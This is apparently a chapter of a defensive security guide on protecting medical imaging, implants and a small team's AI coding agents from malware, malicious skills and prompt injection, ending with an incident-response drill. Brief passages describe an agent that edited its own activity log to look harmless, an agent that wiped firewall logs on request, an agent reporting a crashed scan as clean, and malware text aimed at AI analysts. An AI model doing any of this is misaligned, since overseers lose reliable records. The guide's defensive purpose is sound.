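### Sign the data, and keep a second measurement

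Altered scans are difficult to detect unless the scanner signs each file, as a publisher signs a model file, which makes any later change easy to detect. Mirsky and colleagues call signing the best way to detect their attack, and RSNA also recommends signing scans when they are captured. The standard file format for medical images already has room for a signature, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use it.

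Images have to be signed as close to the sensor as possible, because malware that controls the computer attached to the scanner can alter an image before it is signed. The viewing program also has to check the signature and refuse to show an image that fails, because a doctor in a hurry will probably click past a small warning. Software that legitimately changes an image, for example by sharpening it, will invalidate the signature, so the hospital needs to keep the original and have that software sign its own version.

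A signature doesn't help if malware in the viewing program changes the image after the signature has been checked. It also doesn't protect against a diagnostic model with a backdoor, which can misread a genuine scan. In these cases the doctor needs a second check that bypasses the suspect component. A second AI model that reads the same altered file doesn't provide one, but she could open the signed original on another workstation with different software, compare it with an older scan, or order a different kind of test.

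Nobody can repeat every test, and an extra CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. A reasonable rule is to require independent evidence before any step that is hard to reverse, such as surgery. This rule does not protect a patient whose tumour has been erased from the scan, because a clean result leads to no such step. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a radiologist read a random sample of clean scans directly from the scanner's own storage. To limit automation bias, the radiologist should also read each scan before seeing the model's marks.

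For a brain-controlled wheelchair, the second measurement could come from an ordinary obstacle sensor that stops the motor whatever the decoder outputs. The user should also have a stop switch that doesn't depend on brain signals, or a carer should have one if the user can't operate it.

### Authenticate updates, and fall back to something safe

An implant should accept new software or settings only if it can verify who sent them. It should also refuse old versions, even signed ones, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. These checks fail if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, as attackers did with the publishing tokens for Nx and LiteLLM. They also fail if malware infects the tablet that a clinician uses to adjust the device, because its commands will then carry the clinician's genuine credentials.

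The implant therefore needs built-in limits that no command can override. A stimulator's circuits could cap its current below the level that damages tissue. The device could also change its output only gradually, which would give the patient time to notice something odd and get help. These limits would reduce the harm from a blind attack even if every password had leaked, but they would do less against a targeted attack that stays within the normal range.

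Every device also needs a state it can return to when something goes wrong, but "off" is not always safe. A wheelchair can usually stop, and a patient with an insulin pump can switch to injections if they have the supplies and know the dose. But switching off a deep brain stimulator denies the patient treatment, which is one of the attacks the brainjacking literature describes, and a patient who depends on a pacemaker may not survive without it. For these devices, the fallback should be a simple program with fixed settings that runs without AI and is stored where a radio command can't change it.

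A control room needs the same arrangement on a larger scale, with gauges that operators can read and valves they can work by hand. The operators have to practise using them, because a manual mode that nobody has tried for five years may not work, and the people on duty may not remember how to use it.

### Locking an implant without locking out the ambulance

Strong authentication can hurt patients too. A patient who collapses abroad may arrive unconscious at a hospital that has never treated them, and the doctors may need to change the implant's settings within minutes. If only the patient's own clinic has the key, the authentication will block those doctors as well as attackers.

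Suppose that 100,000 people have the same implant, that 1,000 of them a year need an urgent change at a hospital without the key, and that the delay seriously harms one in 50 of those. The lock then seriously harms 20 people a year. Suppose also that without the lock, an attack over the internet would seriously harm 1,000 patients at once. The lock would prevent more harm than it causes only if such an attack would otherwise happen more often than once every 50 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The absence of confirmed attacks is a reason not to make the lock very strict, but one successful attack on a popular device could reach thousands of people in a day, and past experience is a poor guide to that risk.

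A doctor in an emergency room is standing next to the patient, unlike an attacker on the internet, and many pacemakers already make use of this difference. A magnet held over the chest switches them to pacing at a fixed rate, with no password. A malicious person could do the same, but only to one patient at a time, from a few centimetres away, and with a limited effect.

Manufacturers could apply the same idea to newer implants. Anything sent to the implant over a network should need full authentication, even in an emergency. At the bedside, staff without a key should be able to read the device's status and switch it to its safe program, but not install software or choose arbitrary settings. The implant could vibrate whenever someone uses this access, so that a conscious patient would notice an attempt made in a public place, such as a train. It should also record each use for the patient's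 clinic.

Some emergencies will need more than the safe program. A hospital could then get a temporary code for that one device from a hotline run by the manufacturer, though this works only if the hotline is staffed at all hours and the company is still in business. A single password for all devices would be simpler but much less secure, because thousands of hospitals would have to know it and it would leak. Patients could also carry a code on a card or bracelet. They might lose it or a stranger might read it, but the stranger would still have to get close enough to the device to use it.

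## Containing, detecting and cleaning up an infection

Any of the checks above can fail, so the six-person team also needs a plan for malware that is already running. It may have little time to react. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* says that in the fastest 25% of intrusions in 2025, attackers began taking data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before. Nobody on the team watches for alarms at night, so limits on what an attacker can do must already be in place.

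### Five limits, in the order to add them

The order is a judgement about value for effort in a small team. Nobody seems to have measured it.

A sandbox comes first because it takes perhaps an afternoon to set up and protects most of what is on a laptop. The team runs the agent, and everything the agent installs, in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project. In a sandbox, the Nx malware could still have copied the source code, but it would have found no saved passwords or cloud keys. People often weaken a sandbox for convenience, for example by giving it access to their whole home folder.

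The next step is to give the agent its own account. If the deletion order in Amazon Q had run under such an account, it could have destroyed only the files that account was allowed to change, not the rest of the programmer's disk. The team can also switch off the agent's account without locking out a colleague, and can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that are never changed or that several agents share, and then act under a trusted agent's name.

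Narrow, short-lived keys take more work because someone has to decide what each task needs. The compromised scanner in LiteLLM's build would have found no publishing key to steal if the publishing step alone had been able to request one, valid for a few minutes. Short-lived keys help much less if the malware can reach the program that issues them.

Services should also check permissions at every request. The agencies describe a hypothetical support agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker later takes over its scheduling component. The agent still relies on the start-up check, and the attacker reaches customers' accounts and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

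Limits on outgoing connections come fourth because the list of permitted addresses needs constant upkeep. Such a list would have stopped the fake weather skill on ClawHub from sending OpenClaw's keys to the skill's author. It would not have stopped the Nx malware, which uploaded stolen data to GitHub, a site that programmers can hardly block. It also would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent copies of messages through the same mail service as the originals.

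Logs that the agent can't alter don't stop an attack, but the team will need them afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute described an agent that, when challenged, edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. A copy stored elsewhere would have preserved the original. The agencies give a simpler example, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

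The team should therefore send each log entry immediately to another computer, where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. The entries should cover the agent's commands, the files it opened, the addresses it contacted, and the outside text its model read. Without that text, the team might see that the agent sent a file but not what made it do so. These logs will contain customers' data, so few people should have access to them.

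### Signatures and behaviour

Antivirus software can recognise malware by its signature, a pattern of bytes from an earlier sample. This is fast and rarely raises a false alarm, but it fails when the attacker changes those bytes. Behavioural detection looks for suspicious actions instead, such as opening the browser's password store and then contacting an unfamiliar address.

Both methods may miss instructions written in plain text until an agent acts on them. Even then, the agent's actions may look normal, because coding agents routinely read many files, run commands and install packages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say similarly that when an agent's identity is stolen, a detector trained on normal behaviour may detect nothing until an obvious anomaly appears.

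A general search for odd behaviour can also produce too many alarms. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues built for agents wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, if the team's agents run 1,000 legitimate commands a day, the monitor would raise about 17 false alarms.

It's more practical to watch for a few things the team's agent should never have reason to do, such as opening the browser's password store, changing its own approval settings, starting a second agent, creating a public repository or scheduling a task. The team can also leave a decoy key in the sandbox. The key opens nothing but sends an alert when anyone tries it. An alert almost certainly means trouble, since nobody has an honest reason to use the key. But an attacker may steal the key and never try it, so the lack of an alert means little.

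### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Some malware queries an AI model after infecting a computer, whether or not the malware is hidden in an AI system. This has worried defenders because a model could supply new code or commands that no detection signature covers. In the three best-known cases, the model contributed little.

LameHug was discovered when Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails on 10 July 2025. The emails came from compromised accounts, impersonated ministry officials and targeted government authorities (The Hacker News, 2025). CERT-UA attributed the attack with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state group.

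Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, reports that it posed as an image generator. While the user typed descriptions of pictures, the malware prompted a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face for Windows commands that collect system information and copy documents. It then ran whatever commands the model returned. Google considers this the first malware seen querying a language model in live operations.

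The model wrote commands that any competent Windows administrator could have written, but they weren't stored in the file and could differ between computers. Sophos says examining the file without running it is therefore much less useful, and traffic to AI services is one of the few reliable signs left. Splunk's *Analytics Story* adds that such traffic is unusual in most companies and suggests watching for chains of commands that list a computer's processes and copy its files in bulk.

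Traffic to AI services is a weaker sign of infection on the computers of people who work with AI. The six programmers may download models from Hugging Face themselves, and their agent contacts an AI service all day. They could allow each AI service only for the programs that need it, so that a program posing as an image generator couldn't reach one unnoticed. This would not catch malware that works through an agent already on the computer, as in the Nx attack.

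PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. But in the malware Google examined, the author had disabled the function that replaced the old code, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Its dependence on a Google account was also a weakness, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

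PromptSpy, an Android program that ESET (2026) announced in February, used Gemini only to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps, which made it harder to close. Phones from different makers arrange their screens differently, so the malware sent Gemini a description of the screen and got back instructions on where to tap. Ordinary code did the rest, including recording the screen, capturing the lock-screen PIN and giving the attacker remote control.

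PromptSpy also placed invisible shapes over the buttons for uninstalling it, so a victim had to restart the phone in Safe Mode to remove it. ESET had not seen PromptSpy on any customer's device when it published its findings, and Help Net Security reports a single detection after that. The malware may have been only a trial.

None of the three carried its own model. Recorded Future found no confirmed malware that did, and Sophos regards the idea as theoretical, partly because a useful model makes a very large file. Malware with its own model would not need to contact an AI service, so defenders could not look for that contact, which is the best sign of LameHug.

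### What 12 out of 405 can show

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that, of 405 malware samples collected for having some connection to AI, only 12 (3%) were found on computers running the company's security software. Most of the others were demonstrations of a technique, files that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. The software raised an alert for each of the 12, using the same methods that catch conventional malware.

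Public collections of "AI malware" probably exaggerate how much of it attackers use. For example, ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first AI-driven ransomware, but according to Recorded Future it was a demonstration for an academic paper.

The analysis is much less informative about the threat in 2026. Although Unit 42 published it in August 2026, the data from customers' computers end in June 2025, before the discovery of LameHug, the Nx attack and ClawHavoc. The 3% is also a share of files and doesn't measure the number of victims. One of the 12, an installer for a recipe app, turned up in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

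The researchers searched by fingerprint, so they could find only exact copies of the 405 files. They would have missed a version with one changed byte, which matters for any malware that attackers rebuild often. A firm that starts from known samples also can't discover how many unknown ones its software missed.

The 12 files also had a fairly loose connection to AI. Eight were versions of FunkSec, a type of ransomware that an AI probably helped to write. (The text gives seven, but the list has eight, which fits the total of 12.) Unit 42 takes seven builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance, though a programmer without AI can easily build a program several times a day. The remaining four were a backdoor in the recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, an infostealer, and a file that attackers delivered alongside AI-themed lures.

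Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while it ran. Unit 42's conclusion that AI does not help malware evade detection rests on files that people wrote or advertised with AI, so it doesn't show whether AI helps programs like LameHug evade detection. It also doesn't cover malicious skills or emails, because the researchers were looking for malware files.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, is more pessimistic and describes a move towards the "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* summarises its examples, which include searching for software flaws and writing code that hides malware's purpose. Both companies could be right, because attackers may use AI heavily in their own work while few of their programs contain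 any. Both also sell security products. The team doesn't need to choose between them, since a sandbox limits a malicious program the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Malware that tries to mislead an AI analyst

Security teams increasingly ask AI models to examine suspicious files, and some attackers put prompt injections in their malware for those models to read. FRUITSHELL, a publicly available reverse shell, contains text meant to get it past security systems that use a language model. Google has seen FRUITSHELL in real operations but doesn't report how often the text worked.

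An AI can still help a lot, as Claude did in the LiteLLM case, but the team should treat it as another program exposed to the malware. It should work inside an isolated lab machine that the team can reset and that connects only to the AI provider. The AI should need approval before running the sample or uploading it anywhere, since a file from a victim's computer may contain private data.

The person in charge also has to check the agent's conclusions. If someone asks why a file is malicious, the agent may assume that it is, so a neutral question is better. The agent should cite tool output for each finding, and the person should confirm that the output exists. Important findings need to be checked with a second method, such as watching the program run after reading its code. An agent may also wrongly report a crashed scan as one that found nothing.

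### What the official guidance asks for

The main official document on securing agents is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including the US National Security Agency (NSA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and their Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies advise organisations to give each agent only the privileges it needs, never broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The six-person team's agent, which can read customers' mail and reach cloud keys, breaks that rule. Few software companies are likely to follow it strictly, but it gives the team a reason to ask whether a job needs an agent. The agencies suggest looking first for simpler ways to do repetitive work,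 or dropping work of little value.

They warn that a third-party component may bring more privileges into a system than anyone intended, and note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can therefore use a tool's description to persuade the agent as well as the person, which is another reason not to let agents pick their own add-ons.

None of this guidance is binding. The agencies only recommend what organisations "should" do. CISA can issue binding orders to US civilian agencies, but this document isn't one. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, its taxonomy of attacks mainly defines terms, and its 2026 document on agent security is a request for advice. A customer or an insurer could still make any of these documents binding on the team by writing it into a contract.

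### A drill for a malicious skill

Suppose one of the six programmers reads that a skill the team uses for writing release notes turned malicious in an update nine days ago. The team had forgotten to turn off the skill's automatic updates, so three laptops have the new version. None of them runs the agent in a sandbox.

Deleting the skill won't remove other things it may have left behind. Help Net Security reports that ESET found skills that could run commands, load credentials and download other tools, and nine days is plenty of time to use those abilities.

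| What the skill may have left | Why it survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and login sessions | The attacker has copies | Cancelling them at the service that issued them |
| A scheduled task or a second program | The operating system starts it without the skill | Rebuilding the laptop |
| A line in the agent's memory or in a project's instruction file | The agent loads it from there | Reading and cleaning those files |
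| A change to the source code | It is now part of the product | Reviewing every change from the nine days |
| A forwarding rule in the shared mailbox | The mail provider applies it | Deleting the rule |

There seems to be no official playbook for this kind of incident, so the steps below adapt ordinary incident response to an agent.

1. Isolate. The team disconnects the three laptops from the network but leaves them switched on, because a shutdown erases evidence in memory. From another device, someone disables the agent's accounts and cancels the keys that could do the most damage. The others stop their own agents until somebody has checked them too. The six talk by phone, since the attacker may be reading the mailbox. Nobody asks the agent to investigate or to remove the skill, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions.

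2. Preserve the logs. Before anyone deletes anything, the team copies the skill, the agent's conversations, settings and saved memories, and the list of commands it ran to a drive that it then unplugs. It also downloads the records of its mail, cloud and code-hosting services, which may keep them only for a limited time. Without the skill itself, the team can't work out what it was built to do.

3. List what the agent could reach. The "reach" column of the threat model is the starting point. The list should include everything the agent had permission to open, even if the logs show no sign that it did. A log on the laptop may be incomplete, and the skill may have started a program that the agent's log doesn't cover.

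4. Replace the keys from a clean machine. A new password typed on an infected laptop may go straight to the attacker. The team uses a computer that has never run the agent, and starts with the mailbox, because password-reset links for other services arrive there. For each account, it ends all open sessions as well as changing the password, since a stolen session can keep working without one. It also looks for keys, users and connected applications that the attacker has added. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* attributes 23% of attacks to third-party online applications, where attackers use stolen keys and access tokens to move from one system to another.

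5. Inspect memory and instruction files. Someone reads the agent's saved memories, its summaries of earlier conversations, every AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, the other nine skills and the list of MCP servers. The shared code repository needs special care, because an instruction file there reaches all six laptops and would return after a rebuild. Comparing each file with its version from before the update is faster and safer than looking for suspicious sentences.

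6. Rebuild. The team wipes the three laptops, reinstalls the software from its original sources, and copies back only documents and reviewed code. It doesn't restore the agent's old settings folder from a backup, since the backup may contain the same planted line. If the company released a version of its invoicing software during the nine days, the team reviews the changes and builds that version again on a clean machine.

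7. Tell those affected. Customers need to know which of their records the agent could reach, what the team has confirmed and what it doesn't know yet. If a release may contain malicious code, they need to hear about it immediately. The team should also warn the marketplace and the skill's apparent publisher, who may be another victim. The law does bind the team at this step. In the UK, for example, a company generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The team should therefore make its first report before it has finished the investigation.

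The amount of cleanup depends mostly on how much the agent could reach. If the three laptops held 60 keys and each key took ten minutes to replace, replacing them all would take ten hours. If the agent had run in a sandbox with three keys that had limited permissions, replacing them would take half an hour, and the team could probably delete the sandbox instead of wiping the laptops. The team would still have to review the code and the instruction files, because the agent could change those from inside the sandbox.

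The team should rehearse the drill once with a harmless skill, on an ordinary working day and without warning everyone. A rehearsal can reveal that the only person who can administer the mailbox is on holiday, or that the recovery codes for the password manager are on one of the laptops the team has disconnected.
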